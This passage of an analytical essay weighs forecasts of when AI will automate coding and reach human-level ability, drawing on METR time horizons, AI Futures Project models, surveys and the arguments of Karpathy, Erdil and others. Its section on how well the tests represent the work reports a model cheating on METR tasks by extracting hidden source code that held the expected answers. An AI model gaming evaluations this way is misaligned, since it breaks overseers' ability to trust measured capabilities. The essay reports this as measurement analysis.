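In 2025 titotal objected to this kind of curve in a critique of the timeline model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others had published that spring. The objection was that the shape of the curve largely fixes the date, whatever AI can do today. The numbers above have the same problem. If the best 80% horizon in May 2026 had been 3.1 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, ordinary doubling would delay the one-year task by almost four years, but the steepening curve would delay it by only 11 months. That delay is absurdly short, because an AI with a 3.1-second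 horizon could barely pick a file from a list.

The measurements so far don't settle which curve the trend follows. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but growth has been faster since. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. If he's right, a bend in the horizon trend may show only that an extra hour of task length doesn't always mean the same improvement in ability.

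The AI Futures Project now concedes much of this. It lists the disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from horizons. Lifland says he never fully trusted the old model. The model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, while his own median was 2030, which he thinks now looks more accurate.

The other kind of acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. Suppose AI did all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software would let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. But ideas also get harder to find. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

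$$2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the last. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling is 11% quicker than the one before, and progress runs away until something else limits it. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and the boost fades. So the loop accelerates only if doubling the research input more than doubles software efficiency. The formula also assumes that the AI researchers never have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, which is generous.

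The effect is weaker while people still do part of the research. METR (2026) worked through this case in a July note on researchers at Anthropic. If AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by $M$, and coding takes a share $s$ of their time, their research output grows by a factor of $M^{s}$. If they produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, they do 2.8 times as much research. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' work, applying the same formula to that 2.8 gives progress that is only 1.7 times as fast.

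### The AI Futures forecasts

In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues said this was partly because they had switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Opus 4.6 that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

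The simple relation, applied from the May horizon, implies that the faster doubling moves Kokotajlo's date about 16 months earlier and the lower requirement moves it another six. Most of the change therefore came from a measured trend, and a smaller part came from his impression of one model.

In August the team added two methods that don't depend on horizons. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

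$$\text{months left}=D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{needed}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Together they imply an automated coder in 21 months, in May 2028. The full model, in which automation gradually speeds up progress, gives a date several months earlier.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4, while a METR study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figure was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and 1.04 gives April 2030, though he uses 1.04 only as a lower bound.

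Kokotajlo's doubling time also comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The earlier survey covered some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and reported a median, while the later one reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months after correcting for an unusually strong model and giving weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

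The team's third method compares the annual revenue of the leading AI company with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's results on many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder, then extends the trend to get a date. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise without any change in what the AI can do, because a company devotes more of its chips to customers or raises its margins.

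The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method and all three methods use the same model of how fast effective compute grows. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except for Lifland, who had already seen the output of the simple uplift model. They also admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

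Each of them then adjusted the model's output. Kokotajlo made his date a month earlier after comparing events with AI 2027. Lifland made his later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. With Halstead's inputs, the model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

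For human-level AI, the team forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for it about a year and a half earlier. Halstead thinks it would be quite unlikely to take more than five years after the automated coder, since by then AI would also be designing better chips. But he gives a one in four chance that hidden delays would make the step take at least six months. A superhuman AI researcher is a milestone between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The November forecast was that it will probably arrive in 2027, more than two years earlier than Lifland's August median for the automated coder, which should come first.

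### How well the tests represent the work

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. If those estimates were all twice the true length, the newest models' horizons would also be too long, and the forecast dates would be one doubling time too early. The random error is larger. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If horizons double every four months, moving from one end of that interval to the other changes a forecast by eight months.

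METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) therefore leaves out models above that limit when it extends METR's trend to a 2,000-hour year. It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI products will replace others.

Longer tasks would help, but difficulty may not rise evenly with length even among short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated from the tasks themselves how difficulty rises with length. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

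This matters for the 89-day doubling time, because AI crossed the easy stretch in 2024. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released that May, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, doubling every 2.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, but they suggest a doubling time of about four months rather than three, and they don't justify returning to seven.

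Cheating makes recent scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model solves 45% of eight-hour tasks honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. With the same $\beta$ as before, its 50% horizon is about 6 hours if cheating counts as failure, 11 if METR drops those runs and 16 if cheating counts as success. If horizons double every four months, counting cheating as success rather than failure moves a forecast by more than five months. The right rule isn't obvious, partly because a model that cheats has also shown some skill.

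The most common complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but was improving about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. In later work, METR found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

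In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the tests with real research work, using internal data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Some of this gap was predictable. Kwa and colleagues had found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. METR bases its task lengths on people new to the work, while OpenAI presumably bases its own on someone who knows the code. At the top of that range, familiarity would explain a factor of 18, leaving a factor of less than two unexplained at OpenAI.

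A constant gap would also only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success on long tasks roughly doubled in seven months, which at first seems to contradict him. The last two rows below are rough estimates, made by drawing the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two data points for each month.

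| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The last row is especially rough because it extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks, though it agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. AI at OpenAI seems to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR's tests don't show this split, since the 50% and 80% horizons in the 2025 paper doubled at almost the same rate.

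Part of the explanation may be requests that nobody could carry out, because the instructions were ambiguous or the tools were broken. Even a very capable AI would fail at these, whatever their length. Naam adjusts for them, but the right adjustment is uncertain. Researchers also probably give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the AI Futures Project's horizon method depends on the 80% horizon, and the evidence from real work supports fast growth much less strongly at 80% than at 50%.

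### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its research pace when it let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

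METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, a figure METR calls very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees had said that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

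The estimated speed-up has risen quickly. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more only six weeks earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

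Other explanations are possible. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's acceleration in the public data came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs account for much of it. METR adds that its comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't test these possibilities properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other companies how to go faster.

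Easily checked tasks are a particular problem here because much of research is judgment, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). AI did worse on judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Halstead cites more favourable preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched experts at research taste, but those tasks had checkable answers.

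At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If AI takes over monitoring and people keep doing the other tasks, the speed of research increasingly depends on how quickly people do them. For this reason, a large speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in research in METR's formula.

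None of this gives a value for $r$. AI can double a company's pace at one moment even if each later improvement is harder to find and the boost would fade with a fixed number of chips. Estimating $r$ would require data on how much each increase in research effort has improved software efficiency. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency and found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the result. Based on the public evidence, AI is likely speeding up AI research, but it is still unknown whether the process can sustain itself.

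The difference changes the forecast dates even over the next two years. As a rule of thumb, Naam says that five ECI points double the 80% horizon, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the index grows by 15 points a year. Together these give the four-month doubling time. If the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9, the doubling time would fall to about two months. A one-year horizon would then arrive around the end of 2027, a year and a half earlier than in the table and close to Kokotajlo's August median. This date assumes that Anthropic's acceleration is more than catching up, and that it carries over from tasks with checkable answers to work that takes a person a year.

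## Estimates from the abilities AI still lacks

METR's time horizon reduces what AI can do to one number, which can keep rising even while AI completely lacks an ability that most jobs require. Other forecasters list the abilities that human-level work requires and AI still lacks, estimate how long AI will take to gain each one, and combine the estimates into a date by which it will have them all.

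People who forecast very different dates for human-level AI tend to list similar missing abilities. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed experts, most of whom think that scaling up language models will be enough for AGI. According to UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, AI still fell short on tasks that have hard-to-check results, take people a long time or involve messy surroundings. It also fell short on reliability, learning on the job and original insight. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, summarised interviews with people whose views differ as much as those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong route. The missing abilities in that summary are continual learning (improving from experience after release, as an employee does), long-horizon planning, robustness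 and world models (a grasp of how the physical world behaves).

The dates differ mainly because people disagree about how hard each gap is to close and whether the gaps will close at the same time. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the full report on the UK interviews, leaves open how much of the remaining progress needs new research and how much only needs more computing power.

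### Combining the gaps

Suppose three abilities are missing and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. If they are independent, the chance of having all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one advance would supply all three, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance is 50%. The general rule is

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)$$

A forecaster might give the first ability a 50% chance, and think that achieving it raises the chance of the second to 80% and that achieving both raises the chance of the third to 90%. The chance of achieving all three is then 36%.

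The same assumption changes the median date. The table assumes that each ability has a median arrival date of 2032 and that, starting in 2026, it has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The middle column is for someone who considers the other two columns equally likely.

| Missing abilities | All arrive together | Even odds | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
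| 6 | 2032 | 2039 | 2045 |
| 10 | 2032 | 2042 | 2049 |

Adding seven abilities to the list delays the estimated date by nine years if the abilities arrive independently, but not at all if they arrive together. With ten abilities on the list, the two assumptions give dates 17 years apart. Forecasters usually explain their lists at length but say much less about how the abilities are linked.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the links. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points, so that a well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Seven of the ten scores rose, including reasoning (from 0 to 7) and hearing (from 0 to 6). Scores for speed, accurate recall of stored knowledge, and long-term memory storage didn't change, and both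 models scored zero on long-term memory storage. Two models are a small sample, but the results suggest that most abilities improve together and a few don't. This pattern is closest to the middle column.

Like any inside view, the list may also leave out obstacles that nobody has noticed, or include abilities that AI doesn't need. For example, an AI that keeps good written notes might manage many jobs without a human kind of memory.

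### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents would need about ten years of work before people would hire them as they would an employee or an intern. He said the agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and computer screens badly, and couldn't remember what a user had told them. Fortune (2025) reported this as the slightly different claim that AGI was at least a decade away.

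In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why AGI would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out well or badly. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and on average that felt like a decade to him. He didn't estimate separately how long each missing ability would take.

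Karpathy said that during the day a person builds up something like the text a model is processing, and sleep then works some of it into the brain. Language models have no such step and start every session from the same place. He also thinks reinforcement learning is a very poor way to learn, and called it "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try a maths problem hundreds of times, and training then reinforces every step of the attempts that ended in the right answer, including the mistaken ones.

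He expects slower progress than many colleagues partly because of his experience with coding agents. While he was writing an unusual program for training a small chatbot, the agents kept trying to replace his own method of synchronising the chips with the standard one. He concluded that they were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which is the kind AI research needs. This evidence is now dated, because METR has since estimated that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

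Karpathy's history of the field suggests that some gaps may have to close one after another, so that the waits add up. In its early years OpenAI tried to train agents to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard. The attempt failed because random clicking almost never earned a reward, and researchers could make progress only once they had language models to build on. If three abilities each take a median of six years, and work on each starts only when the previous one is finished, the median date for having all three is 2049 instead of 2040.

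### Erdil's two decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, has a median of about 2045 for AI that can do everything a remote worker does, and gives it around a 30% chance by 2035. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) relies partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Evolution refined seeing, moving and acting in the world over a very long time, but hardly shaped our ability to do arithmetic. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a question online, which suggests that the abilities AI still lacks are the ones that need the most computation.

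He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If each brain does $10^{15}$ operations per second, all human brains together do about $10^{25}$. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 did about $4\times10^{21}$, or 2,500 times less. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy enough chips to do about $10^{26}$ operations per second in 20 years.

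Erdil checks this by asking when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year, which is about what he estimates the world pays for work that people could do remotely. As of April 2025, that would have taken seven or eight years of steady exponential growth. He thought growth would slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled only about twice since, after inflation.

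Nvidia's revenue growth hasn't slowed so far. The company reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. At that pace, its annual revenue would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032. If the growth rate instead starts falling now by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's middle scenario, revenue would reach that level in 2044. Fifteen months of faster growth than he expected therefore change his forecast little, as long as the slowdown still comes.

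Erdil would be proved wrong fastest if AI sped up its own development. He thinks this is unlikely to happen early, because a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs and better algorithms depend on experiments that need a lot of computing power. He gives a 10% chance that algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold within a decade without much growth in the stock of chips.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize with Erdil, counts abilities more directly. He told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, such as playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning. He said those that remain might include staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently and fully understanding sound and images. Three more at that rate would take nine years, until 2034.

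Besiroglu also measures the rate in computing power, at one major ability for every thousandfold increase in the size of training runs. At that rate, three more abilities would need a billionfold increase, but he thinks the world can afford only three or four more tenfold increases before AI takes up a sizable share of the world's output. If training runs grow fivefold a year for three and a half tenfold increases and 1.4-fold a year after that, the third ability arrives in the late 2060s. Both calculations use the same list and the same history, and Besiroglu's own date is between their results, about five years before Erdil's.

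### Whether the present route leads there

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that forecasters should extend trends in language models at all. One of his arguments is about errors. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each token, with no way back, then an answer of $n$ tokens stays right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

The formula assumes that a model can't correct itself. With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, it gives a 5,000-token answer a 0.7% chance of being right. But models now often notice their mistakes and go back to correct them, and METR has measured success on tasks that take people many hours, so the formula no longer describes models well.

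LeCun's argument about data has held up better. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much information through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. Text leaves out most of what children learn by watching objects fall, break and block each other, so he wants models that learn to predict the world from video. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade, and probably much longer.

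Many researchers share part of his doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, says it is unclear whether today's paradigm, or an extension of it, is enough for AGI.

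The question behind the 76% figure asked whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI and gave no date, so the figure doesn't show that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI in 2028 would answer "unlikely", as would someone who expects no AGI this century. The 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. In AI Impacts' latest survey of much the same field, the median forecast for HLMI was 2042, so many researchers seem to doubt that scaling is enough and still expect human-level AI within a couple of decades.

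The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts more of the current approach but thinks its easy gains are running out. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every run. He also considers it inefficient, because 10,000 times more of this training gives about the same gain as letting a model think 100 times longer.

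Ord thinks companies can still scale up this training about a hundredfold, which he estimates would help as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time. He expects little slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. That slowdown would push back other people's dates for AGI, though it doesn't give a date itself. For example, if the remaining gaps would take three more years to close at the pace of October 2026, but the pace halves at the start of 2027, they would close in mid-2032 instead of late 2029.

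Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so long thinking may not stay expensive. It also considers the data on how reinforcement learning scales too limited for firm conclusions. Ord's other point is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning works best where software can score the result, and several of the gaps on everyone's list are in work that software can't score.

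Lack of money could also limit progress. The published highlights of LEAP's spring 2026 round omit the panel's answers about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but panelists gave some reasons in an earlier round. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some argued that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble. Others expected better agents to let companies raise revenue dramatically without hiring. Panelists with similar forecasts often disagreed deeply about the reasons, so they would also disagree about which news should change their forecasts.

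### The case that one breakthrough is enough

Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition with Hendrycks, answered Karpathy within days. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) take the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and sort the advances each one needs into three sizes. The smallest is ordinary engineering, the next is a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, and the largest is a change as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

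Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close nearly all the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. If scores kept rising at that rate, models would match the average person by mid-2026. GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests that known methods can solve the problem. Their evidence is weakest for world models. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models barely beat chance. They expect general progress to improve this ability along with the others, but this is a hope that no trend supports.

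The exception is long-term memory storage, for which Khoja and Hiscott think AI needs one standard breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these numbers.

A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, so reaching 95 requires at least half marks for memory storage, the only ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A straight line through the two models' total scores is therefore misleading, although it reaches 95 in September 2028, close to his median.

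A better way to compare Khoja with the others is to borrow Besiroglu's rate of one major advance every three years. If advances arrive at random at that average rate, one after another, the median wait for $n$ of them is about $3(n-\tfrac{1}{3})$ years. Counting from October 2025:

| Major advances still needed | Median date | Forecast with a similar date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2027 | Khoja (2028) |
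| 4 | Late 2036 | Karpathy (about 2035) |
| 7 | Late 2045 | Erdil (2045) |

If one advance is needed, the chance of having it is 65% by the end of 2028 and 82% by the end of 2030. Khoja's numbers are the same or a little lower, which leaves some room for the other gaps to take longer than he expects. None of these forecasters derived a date this way, and they forecast different milestones. Erdil's includes every remote job, while Khoja's leaves out specialised professional skills. But the table shows roughly how many hard problems each would have to believe are left. There is no agreed way to count them, and people who looked at the same models in the same year could reasonably have counted one or seven.

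### Gaps that closed in 2025 and 2026

Models have since passed several tests of the abilities that these arguments say AI lacks. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott wrote that AI was still below human level on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. They suspected that models had trouble seeing the grids, since models did much worse when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing the logic. The best systems scored in single digits on the harder ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, but in February 2026 Google reported a verified score of 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

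ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Besiroglu had said he would change his mind if an AI finished a newly released video game it had never seen, and this test is fairly close to that. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, released them in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for running models and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

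Astra's two scores came from the same model, so better handling of its working material was enough to close the rest of the gap. This supports the view that software around a model can make up for a missing ability, in this case memory. It is weaker evidence about jobs, where relevant events may have happened months earlier. The games are also much smaller than the commercial ones Besiroglu had in mind.

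The change in mathematics was just as large. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had reached 97.6% on a version that Epoch AI had corrected after finding many errors. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't reason through unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence about original insight, because the researchers who wrote the problems had already decided what was worth solving.

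These results are evidence against long estimates for any gap that has a good test. They don't show that untested gaps are closing as quickly, because companies can train models on tests that software can score. UK AISI makes the same point about mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check and so give researchers a clear signal for improving a model. If tests help to close the gaps they measure, the tested gaps are a biased sample, and the remaining gaps will increasingly be ones nobody knows how to measure.

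### Gaps with no agreed test

Learning on the job is the most important of these, since both Karpathy and Khoja treat it as central to their forecasts. Existing tests mostly check whether a model can use facts from earlier in a long conversation. No standard test gives a model a job for six months and checks whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the start. Khoja and Hiscott warn that keeping a great deal of text in a model's context can mask its inability to learn for a session, but not for months.

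Researchers can measure reliability, but they don't agree on how much of it human-level work needs. A worker who gets 99% of steps right and never notices an error finishes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time, which rises to 90% if the worker gets 99.9% of steps right. A worker who catches most errors can get by with a much lower success rate per step, and errors do more harm in some jobs than in others. UK AISI cites an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine and the model failed to make a profit. Failures like this show that AI still lacks something, but they don't give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

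Because tests were lacking, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked which cognitive limitations its panelists would still consider serious in 2030. The answers can be scored, but they are again forecasts of how a panel will vote.

Most of these estimates deliberately exclude physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out because they wanted to measure mental ability, and Erdil's 2045 estimate covers only remote work. HLMI includes every physical task, so a forecast for it must also account for physical skill. If remote work and physical work each had a 50% chance of full automation by 2045, the chance of both would be 25% if they were independent and 50% if the same advances automated both.

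## How base rates and other people's views enter an estimate

A forecaster who has estimated a date from trends or from the abilities AI still lacks can also ask how long comparable projects took and what other informed people think. Either answer can move the date by decades. In 2015 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed a sign that surveyed researchers might not have looked at their own field's record.

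### Grace's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers in conversation how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists answers such as 5% from Melanie Mitchell, who works on reasoning by analogy, and 5 to 10% from a few people at an AI conference. Only one person had seen progress speed up. If twenty years cover 5 to 10% of the way, the rest takes 180 to 380 years at the same speed, whereas earlier surveys had put human-level AI thirty or forty years away.

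Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, offered nine explanations. Several involve possible flaws in how Hanson collected his answers. He had only a few, perhaps from people who work in slow subfields or are hard to impress. The people willing to answer him may differ from those willing to name a date, and some may have been going along with him, since their answers agreed with his own views. Two other explanations are that guesses about how much of the way to human level has been covered may be meaningless, and that guesses about the date may be.

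In her title, she attributes the difference to the planning fallacy. People asked when human-level AI will arrive tend to picture the project, while people asked how far a subfield has come look at its record. If she is right, the later date deserves more trust.

The last three explanations would make the answers compatible. A few fast subfields might produce human-level AI by themselves, so the slow ones wouldn't matter. Researchers might expect faster progress for reasons that questions about the past don't capture. Or they might take steady exponential growth for granted and not call it acceleration.

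Plausible rates of acceleration could bring a field to human level within 40 years. A field that covered 10% of the way in the past 20 years will cover the other 90% in the next 40 if its speed doubles every 15 years. If it covered only 5%, its speed has to double every ten years. But at these rates, the field would have become 2.5 to 4 times as fast during the 20 years Hanson asked about, and nearly all of his respondents would have had to miss the speedup.

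The 2016 AI Impacts survey put a version of Hanson's question to many more people. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that extrapolating from all the answers gives 2056, close to the 2061 that respondents gave when asked directly. So Hanson's small sample probably explains a lot. However, extrapolating only from people with at least 20 years in their subfield, who most resemble his respondents, gives 2162.

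Veterans remember slower years, which lowers their estimate of the average speed of progress, but this can't explain the whole gap. In the example above, where speed doubles every 15 years, a straight line through the past 20 years puts human level 180 years away, and one through the past five puts it 131 years away. In the survey, the figures were 142 years for veterans and 36 for everyone. Either the veterans work in slower subfields or newcomers overestimate how much of the progress toward human level they have seen.

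In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human level their area of AI had come since they started working in it. They then projected the remaining time by assuming progress would continue at the same speed. For example, if someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way, the projection is another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 when the survey asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 when it asked about full automation of labor (FAOL). Allowing for acceleration would shorten the 19 years, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

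The figures of 19 and 24 years are consistent, because 19 is for a typical area and the timing of HLMI depends on the slowest one.

Asking researchers what share of the way to human level a field has come made their dates look far too early in 2015, but made their HLMI date look slightly late in 2023. This is a reason not to treat the question as a neutral check. To answer it, researchers must judge how far off human level is, and a couple of impressive years can change that judgment a great deal.

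### A forecast from a record of failure

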